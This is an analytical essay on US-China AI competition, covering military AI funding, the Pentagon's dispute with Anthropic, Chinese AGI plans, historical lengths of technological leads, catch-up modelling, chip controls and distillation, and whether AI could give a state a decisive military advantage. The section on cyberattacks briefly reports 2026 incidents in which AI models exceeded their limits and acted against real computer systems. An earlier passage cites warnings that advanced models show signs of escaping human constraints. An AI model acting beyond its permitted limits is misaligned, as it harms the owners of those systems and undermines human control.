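Trump met the heads of the largest American AI companies and announced a "Super Intelligence Force" the following week, on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. The name marks a change from Krishnan's view that AGI was a distraction.

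### Who pays

The American government spends heavily on its armed forces, but until recently only a small part of that went openly to AI.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Pentagon request for AI, 2021** | about $0.8 billion |
| **Pentagon request for AI, 2024** | $1.8 billion |
| **Federal spending on non-military AI research, fiscal 2025** | about $3.3 billion |
| **Private investment in AI in the United States, 2024** | over $109 billion |
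| **Draft defence appropriations, fiscal 2027** | $1,073 billion |

The Pentagon figures come from Transformer, the next two from Segal, and the last from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. In 2024 private investors put about 60 times as much money into American AI as the Pentagon requested for it. Federal spending on non-military AI research was about a tenth of the $32 billion a year that the National Security Commission on AI wanted by 2026.

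The Pentagon's figures understate how much it uses AI. It buys most of its command software from the same operating accounts that pay for training and maintenance, so no single budget line shows the total. Sharing those accounts also puts AI funding at risk when money runs short. In 2026 a war with Iran drained them, and in June the White House asked Congress for another $87.6 billion, mostly for defence. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that none of it was set aside for the AI software that Trump had just ordered everyone to adopt. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey's company sells such software, an interest he discloses, but the figures support him.

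According to Hegseth's memorandum, the Pentagon plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI. In the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the government paid for the technology and decided what it was for, whereas most of AI's investors expect to earn their money back from businesses and consumers. The military is a demanding customer, but AI would exist without it.

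### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies that sell AI to the military may set limits on its use, and their employees may object to the work. In 2018, Google's employees pushed the company out of Project Maven. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In contract talks the next month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts.

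But the government could not easily do without the company. Segal notes that American forces were using Claude in their operations against Iran at the time. In September, Klare reported that many federal agencies still used Claude in some form and that the dispute was before a federal court.

The Pentagon argues, with good reason, that soldiers who depend on a system in combat cannot have its maker object partway through an operation, and that voters elect the government but not Anthropic's managers. But "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because many of the rules on autonomous weapons come from the Pentagon's own directive, which Trump has told it to rewrite. Segal also observes that the leading AI companies understand their models better than the officials who regulate them do. A company may therefore know that its model is unfit for a task that the law permits.

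China's government has less trouble of this kind. Its policy of military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI from companies to the armed forces. Segal thinks company and state interests sometimes diverge in China too, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command. He counts this stability as an advantage over the United States. American companies have more freedom to refuse, which may delay the Pentagon, but that freedom may also partly explain why they attract so much talent and capital.

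### China's plans

China's AI+ Initiative, the most complete statement of its current AI policy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Like an earlier programme for the internet, it promotes adoption across many industries, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the People's Daily, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. CERRE also finds that Chinese policy is broadening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy.

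China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a national goal. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a technology useful in many fields more than a machine that outthinks people.

China's military aims are more ambitious, as Xi's 2017 call for faster "intelligentisation" showed. An army can compete for better drones, targeting and cyberattacks without its government trying to build AGI. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official whom Klare quotes, thinks Beijing is "already racing" for AI that can find flaws in computer code, which would help both hackers and defenders.

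Chinese officials have also begun to write about the dangers. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders see AI only as a technology like electricity. What they will do is still uncertain, because a government that expects an intelligence explosion has reason both to prevent one and to seek control of the first.

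### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Doubters have the better evidence so far. The method American companies favour for reaching AGI requires enormous numbers of chips working together, but Chinese authorities have made no concerted effort to bring China's computing power under central control. Rendall and colleagues add that AI lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. American physicists stopped publishing on fission during the Second World War, whereas Chinese AI companies release many of their models for anyone to download.

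Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, likewise argues that the two countries are not converging on one path to leadership in AI.

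However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Public plans are also weak evidence about secret ones, as the Soviet Moon programme showed.

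The spending comparison is harder to interpret. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time it went public, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The gap may reflect China's constraints more than its ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make no sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the reason for China's restraint, more chips could change its behaviour even if its ambitions stayed the same.

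On balance, China is competing hard in AI and wants it for its armed forces, but its government does not seem to have committed to a national effort to build AGI. The clearest sign of a change would be the state starting to gather chips and researchers into its own project. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could itself persuade Beijing to start one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant at a meeting say that the plan's opening line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

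### Who promotes the idea of a race

Many Americans believe China is racing to AGI, though it is not clear that it is. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, attributes much of this belief to technology companies. The Transformer article, written by one of the four, gives their main examples.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let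 China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America had to win "the AI War".

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* also finds that people with industry motives have used the idea of a race since the mid-2010s mainly to resist regulation. But companies draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic says the United States must keep advanced chips from China to win, while Nvidia, which makes them, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each conclusion suits the company's business or its existing beliefs, so a government can learn very little about what to do from their agreement that there is a race.

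Politicians did not need companies to tell them that China was a rival. American worries about losing a race date from China's national AI plan of 2017. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, a leading Republican said that America had to beat China in AI and a leading Democrat said "we want to win against China". Aircraft companies had similarly profited from the missile gap, but they did not invent Khrushchev's boasts. Hardly anyone who writes about the subject is a complete outsider. The Transformer article, for example, discloses that the publication's main funder once paid for some of the research that shaped Biden's chip controls.

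In earlier work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the narrower claim that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. That is consistent with what China has published. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a related argument that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Those companies would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

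### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that developers needed more time to make it safe. In January he had urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. He now proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

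He would let American companies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Sebastian Raschka and Epoch AI measure that lead in months. He wrote that if China got ahead, its projects would be able to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)", so he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them.

This rule makes the amount of caution depend on an estimate of the rival's progress, and governments have a poor record with such estimates. An American government that imagined another missile gap would allow its companies no time for caution. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the country must lead in, how large the lead must be and how long it must last. A country could have the best model and still lack the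 factories, minerals and trained units it needs to fight with drones.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals help Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. He compares the evaluators to the auditors of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, because the evaluators would lack government power and might hope for jobs at the companies they were checking. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for a cold war over AI.

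*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. But Amodei is not in the US government, which was selling China some of the chips he wanted to withhold. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the better point that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI while trying to hold China back. These aims are compatible only if China would agree to limits in order to get chips, or feared the technology enough to accept limits while behind. Stalin would not accept the Baruch Plan in 1946, when the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons.

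### Talks and signatures

Governments have started to discuss limits on AI. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

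Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without saying what these were. The Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said more specifically that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

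Voice of America did not find that agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks. Bessent's description would cover both a person who chooses each target and a person who presses a button to approve a thousand targets chosen by a machine. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, limited how many interceptors each side could have, and each side could count the other's from space.

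## How long do technological leads last?

Amodei's plan would let American AI companies slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese companies, so it matters how long such leads last. Past leads in military technology lasted from four months to more than thirty years.

| | First | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite** | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
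| **Synchronised machine gun** | Germany, mid-1915 | Britain, spring 1916 | About 10 months |
| **Dreadnought battleship** | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| **Two-stage hydrogen bomb** | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| **Atomic bomb** | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| **Multiple-warhead missile** | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | Nearly 5 years |
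| **Stealth aircraft** | United States, October 1983 | China, 2017 | About 34 years |

For bombs and satellites, the dates are those of the first successful test or launch. For the other rows, they are when each side first had the weapon in service. The rival's version had to be of the same kind, but it did not have to be as good or as numerous. (The missiles in the table can send each of their warheads to a different target.)

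Other reasonable rules would change the results. The American lead in hydrogen bombs falls to nine months if the simpler Soviet device of August 1953 counts. The German lead in fighters falls to about six months if the French Nieuport 11 counts, although its gun fired over the propeller instead of through it. China's J-20 has more in common with the F-22, which entered service in 2005, than with the F-117 of 1983. Measured from the F-22, the stealth lead was about twelve years.

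The choice of cases could also make the table's median lead of three years misleading, because in all seven cases a rival wanted the same thing and eventually got it. The table omits the Moon landing because the Soviet Union never matched it, so that lead has no end date. It omits radar because Britain, Germany and the United States all developed it in the 1930s, and no one gained much of a lead. The stealth lead was long partly because the Soviet Union collapsed eight years after the F-117 entered service, and China needed time to become rich enough to compete.

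### Money, organisation and complexity

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argues that a military innovation spreads quickly when it is cheap and easy for armed forces to absorb. Its cost depends on its unit price and on whether the technology has a commercial market. It is harder to absorb the more it disrupts what a force sees as its main job or threatens the standing of important people such as fighter pilots.

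The synchronised gun was cheap and pilots wanted it, whereas stealth aircraft were expensive, had no civilian use, and even the US Air Force was reluctant to buy the first one. A military can also lose its lead in a technology it invented by failing to adapt. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first expected its aircraft to act as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies changed naval warfare by using carriers as mobile airfields.

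Horowitz thinks AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. Similar software can label holiday photographs and pick out vehicles in drone video. If the best military uses stay this close to civilian ones, they should spread quickly and leads should be short. Leads would last longer if the best uses came from defence laboratories, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing power. He was writing about AI built for single tasks, but his argument also applies to today's general models, which are commercial products that cost a great deal to train.

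In *Why China has not Caught up yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that weapons have become so much more complex that latecomers have largely lost the advantage of copying the leader's research without paying for it. Many scholars had assumed that latecomers still had this advantage. Imperial Germany could build a ship comparable to the *Dreadnought*, while China struggled to build fighters as good as American ones, despite modern communications and a global trade in components. Replying to a critic in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

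Much of the skill needed to reach that standard is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and can't fully explain it. In a War on the Rocks essay, the Gillis quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

The critic, also writing in The Diplomat (2019), replied that governments restrict exports of military technology because the technical barriers to copying it are not high enough on their own. He also said the Gillis paid little attention to the arms trade, through which a state can buy advanced weapons and learn from them. China bought Russian fighters and learned from them, and has since built the J-20 in large numbers and fitted it with Chinese engines. The Gillis were right that catching up was slow and expensive, but complexity did not prevent China from doing it.

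### What spies can and cannot steal

The first Soviet atomic bomb closely copied an American design, and historians commonly estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and train people to run them. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that a country that hacks the plans of a modern weapon faces a similar problem, because its engineers still have to go through long and costly trial and error.

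*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the commission that advises Congress on China (USCC), gave espionage a larger role. It attributed improvements in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing and access to foreign technology, some bought and some stolen. The two views are compatible, since stolen plans may help a country build a good weapon without helping it match the best.

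A trained AI model is a file, so a thief with enough suitable chips can run it immediately, whereas someone who steals the plans for a jet engine still has to build it. But whoever steals a model would still need skilled researchers to develop a better one, and would fall behind again without them.

### How far behind are the best open models?

Researchers judge whether a rival has caught up in AI by comparing models' scores on standard tests, because AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test explosion. They often compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight model is Chinese, so the gap between the two groups is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

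*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

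These figures depend on the measurement date. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot made it available for download on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. Moonshot had launched the model as a service eleven days earlier, when the company itself was only about 53 days behind.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026 by Lee and Barry for the research group Epoch AI, compared models on an index of hacking skills. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*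 The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The gap between American and Chinese AI models can disappear on a single test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

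The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

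All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios reported in August that some American laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. If so, the gap between public models could shrink even as the gap between laboratories grew.

### A model of catching up

If the leader stopped, how long would the follower take to catch up? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out for two countries considering a pause in AI development. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. In the simplest version, the catch-up time is

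T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

Here T* is in months, G is the capability gap when the leader stops, a is the follower's monthly gain from its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from research when the leader stops.

In Gan's example, the raw lead is six months, which is how long the follower would take to close the gap at its initial speed. It actually takes twelve months, because there is less to copy as it gets closer. The raw lead is G/(a + δG), so the ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, where u = δG/a. This ratio is 12/6 = 2, so u is about 3.9. Diffusion therefore provides 3.9/4.9, or about 80 percent, of the follower's initial progress, and δ is about 0.13 per month.

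Suppose the gap is 100 points. The follower initially gains about 13 points a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. After six months it has closed 69 points, but diffusion has slowed so much that the last 31 take another six months.

Halving diffusion less than doubles the catch-up time, because the follower's own research continues as before. With δ at 0.066 and u at 1.95, the formula gives about 16.3 months. Gan's fuller version, in which computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, gives 14.9 months.

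| Change to the example (fuller version) | Months to catch up |
|---|---|
| **None** | 12.0 |
| **Growth of the follower's research capacity halved** | 13.3 |
| **Follower's own research 25 percent slower** | 13.5 |
| **Diffusion halved** | 14.9 |
| **Both sides have already paused for a year while their computing power grew** | 8.6 |
| **Follower has the leader's computing power and copies nothing** | 4.4 |

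The last two rows show why a capability gap is a poor measure of safety. After a year's pause, the gap is unchanged, but a follower that broke the agreement could close it faster because it would have more chips. A follower with as much computing power as the leader is also six months behind, but because it relies on its own research, its progress doesn't slow as it catches up.

A leader that keeps advancing does much better. If its pace is steady, the gap stops changing once the follower gains as much each month as the leader does. With the numbers above, the follower stays six months behind indefinitely. Halving diffusion would eventually double that lag to twelve months. Open-weight models have similarly followed closed ones for years without overtaking them. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep opening up new tasks.

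Gan estimated, rather than measured, the share of progress that comes from diffusion. The estimate uses a lag and a catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI has automated the engineering work of building AI. The estimate is also sensitive to these inputs. If catching up takes twelve months, a raw lead of four months implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, while a raw lead of eight months implies 58 percent. The model is more useful for understanding how the causes fit together than for predicting how long China would need.

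### Chip controls and distillation

Export controls on chips are an attempt to lengthen the American lead by slowing China's research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* casts doubt on how well they work. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power through the cloud and worked harder on efficiency. One of them, DeepSeek, trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 on H800 chips, which were less capable than the best American ones. The article also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents.

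None of this shows that the controls failed. A company can file more patents and still be unable to make enough advanced chips, and DeepSeek might have done better with better hardware. In Gan's example, chip limits have a modest effect because the follower gets most of its progress from diffusion, so they would matter more if there were less to copy. In the simple formula, slowing the follower's research by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to its catch-up time, or about one month if diffusion is halved first.

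Distillation, by contrast, helps a follower shorten the lead. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This is cheaper than discovering everything independently. But distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because a model trained only to imitate a stronger one has nothing left to learn once it matches it.

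In the autumn of 2026, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and US security agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of using it. Chinese developers had released no flagship models since late July, which some people took as proof that they could not advance without copying. Moonshot then launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth in the world. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese columnist She Zongming (2026) called this the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot had earlier attributed the gains in its previous model, Kimi K3, to its own design advances.

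The release of Moonshot's model makes it unlikely that blocking distillation would stop Chinese progress altogether. But one model is not conclusive evidence, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or found ways around them. To block distillation completely, a company would also have to stop selling access to its best models, losing the income that pays for the next ones.

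### Do leads in AI erode or compound?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that an AI lead is too brief to justify giving up safety rules for speed. On a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had much more computing power and private investment.

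The article offers several explanations for why competitors catch up in AI. The cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. Training a model to perform at GPT-3's level cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Developers openly released about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers, and 47 percent of the top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China.

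Some of the article's evidence exaggerates the convergence. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap between the two countries' best models fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. But by then the top models were getting most of the answers right, which left little room for a gap. Raschka's comparisons avoid this problem by measuring the gap in time, and they still support the main point, since several leading open-weight models were only about two to six months behind at release.

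Although rivals have matched each American model within months, American companies have stayed ahead by releasing better ones. The article shows that a single burst of speed is unlikely to produce a lasting advantage, but not that the United States will lose a lead it keeps renewing.

Such a lead might even grow, because companies can use better AI to develop the next generation. In Gan's scenario, AI progresses in 18 months from automating engineering to surpassing the best human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. By Gan's equations, a rival that stayed six months behind throughout would trail by about 10 percent of that progress after six months, and by about 70 percent when the leader finished.

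More computing power would help the leader pull away. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But extra chips bring diminishing returns. Gan assumes a developer needs four times the computing power to double its pace of research. At that rate, about seven times as many chips would make research about 2.7 times as fast, before counting any help from better AI.

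So far, public models show little sign of a compounding lead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag of the best open models fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026, even as the United States was acquiring most of the chips. If AI-run research did begin to compound, the gains would probably appear first in models that companies kept for their own use. Rivals would also find those models harder to distil, so diffusion would slow just as the leader sped up. A government that relied on public tests could still measure a lag of a few months long after the real gap had widened.

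## Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

If AI-run research does begin to compound, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could make it up. Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it to argue that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence before China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness, he predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. The argument has four steps:

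1. AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, so progress speeds up.
2. The state that gets there first pulls further ahead of its rivals.
3. It turns its better AI into weapons, cyberattacks or industrial output that rivals cannot answer.
4. It finds a way to defeat or get around its rivals' nuclear weapons.

Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 41 percent chance. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the conclusion's chance falls to about 6 percent.

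Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War, in which he estimates that the coalition's technology was two or three decades ahead of Iraq's. He reasons that if superintelligence can fit decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

The length of the lead matters a great deal. Suppose AI made military technology advance ten times as fast, a speed-up that Microsoft's chief executive has set as a goal for chemistry and materials science, according to *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). A lead of two or three years would then equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, matching the coalition's lead over Iraq. A lead of six months would equal only five years, about as long as the American lead in multiple-warhead missiles, which did not give the United States a decisive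 advantage over the Soviet Union. Even the longer lead might not be decisive against a stronger opponent, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and its troops made mistakes that a more capable army might avoid.

### From a small lead to a large one

Evidence is growing that AI speeds up AI research, which bears more directly on the argument than AI's other recent advances. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the work AI coding agents now do for AI developers may be the start of a self-reinforcing cycle.

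AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 are good evidence that it can reason at a high level, but weak evidence that it can produce working weapons. As Pruet and colleagues note, AI has advanced fastest on problems with clearly right and wrong answers. A computer can check a proof, but engineers have to test a submarine detector at sea, and no one can rehearse a nuclear first strike.

Faster research would not necessarily widen a lead, because the rival's research might speed up too. The research organization RAND built a model of competing blocs that differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Under some assumptions the blocs converge, and under others the gap grows irreversibly. It can grow because the best AI speeds up further progress in AI, or because widespread use earns money for more investment. If the money matters more than the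 faster progress, the country that adopts AI most thoroughly may win. China's AI+ Initiative would then be a better strategy for taking the lead than its critics assume.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a state with a large lead in AI could use it to interfere with its rivals' AI projects. This would make a temporary lead last, but the state would have to act before its rivals had AI good enough to defend themselves.

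### From a better model to a stronger military

James Fearon, whose model of arming appeared earlier, explains in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) why he doubts that better AI would quickly become military power. Even if AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of disputed details, and train units to use the drones.

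These delays can erase a short lead in AI. If the drones take five years to reach the troops and the rival's AI is six months behind, the rival could have a similar design four and a half years before the leader's drones enter service. The leader stays ahead only if it is also quicker at building and training, or if its AI shortens those delays. Fearon therefore thinks the largest military gains may go to the state that uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, a change that depends on its government and society as well as its AI.

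Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a point similar to that of Pruet and colleagues. He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut.

People who have worked inside the American system largely agree. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The institute sent 350 invitations and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent of respondents had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had done so for ten years.

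The institute recruited participants through its contacts and their suggestions, so the sample may contain too many people who already consider AI important. All participants were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

| View | Share | People asked |
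|---|---|---|
| **AI as capable as people in every field will arrive by 2035** | 80% | All |
| **Cyber defence is among AI's best military opportunities** | 73% | All |
| **AI speeding up decisions beyond human command is a top-three military risk** | 62% | All |
| **AI will favour cyber attackers over defenders** | 57% | 42, mostly cyber experts |
| **AI will affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability** | 76% | 42, mostly defence and weapons experts |

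When the institute asked what would help or hinder the military in adopting AI, respondents most often mentioned people who understand it. Many complained that the armed forces keep their data in separate systems that cannot exchange it. Slow purchasing came up in about a quarter of the answers on obstacles. One respondent thought the military that learned fastest would beat the others even if its AI was slightly worse, which is close to what Biddle concluded about skill in the Gulf War.

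The respondents know these delays firsthand, but a frightened government can move faster. Even so, the Manhattan Project took three years from the approval of its factories to its first test, which is several times as long as the current American lead in AI models.

It is also unclear whether better weapons would make conquest easier. Fearon guesses that on land, AI would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors can find them and more accurate fire can hit them. He points to Ukraine's use of drones to slow Russian advances, but he also notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

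### Cyberattacks

A lead of months could matter more in cyberwarfare, because a cyberattack needs no new factory. In July and August 2026, several companies and a government institute disclosed incidents in which AI models had exceeded their limits and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that AI can now carry out a hack from start to finish. This ability is more relevant to war than a high score on a general test, since disabling an enemy's radar or supply network could clear the way for an attack.

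The incidents also suggest that no country has a monopoly on the capability, because one of the models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was Chinese. Breaking into a company's computers is also easier than disabling a whole military at a chosen moment. The attacker would need to know which systems mattered, get into the ones with no outside connection, and take advantage of the damage before the enemy repaired it.

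Fearon thinks that if both sides are good at hacking, war could become slightly less likely, because no commander could be sure that a complicated operation would work when the enemy might already be inside the systems needed to carry it out. He is more worried that one side could learn to find every intrusion in its own networks while shutting down its opponent's networks. That could greatly help its conventional forces for a while, though he does not know whether this scenario is realistic.

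### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state made rich by AI would have more tanks and drones than a nuclear-armed rival, but the rival could still destroy some of its cities. To escape that threat, the richer state would have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop them from reaching their targets.

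Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up undersea sensing research tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the ordinary rate, while the United States was still putting its new Columbia-class submarines into service. Superconducting sensors, for example, can detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they need extreme cold. If AI discovered materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, a navy could more easily spread such sensors across the sea. As of February 2026, AI showed promise in the search for these materials but had produced no confirmed breakthrough.

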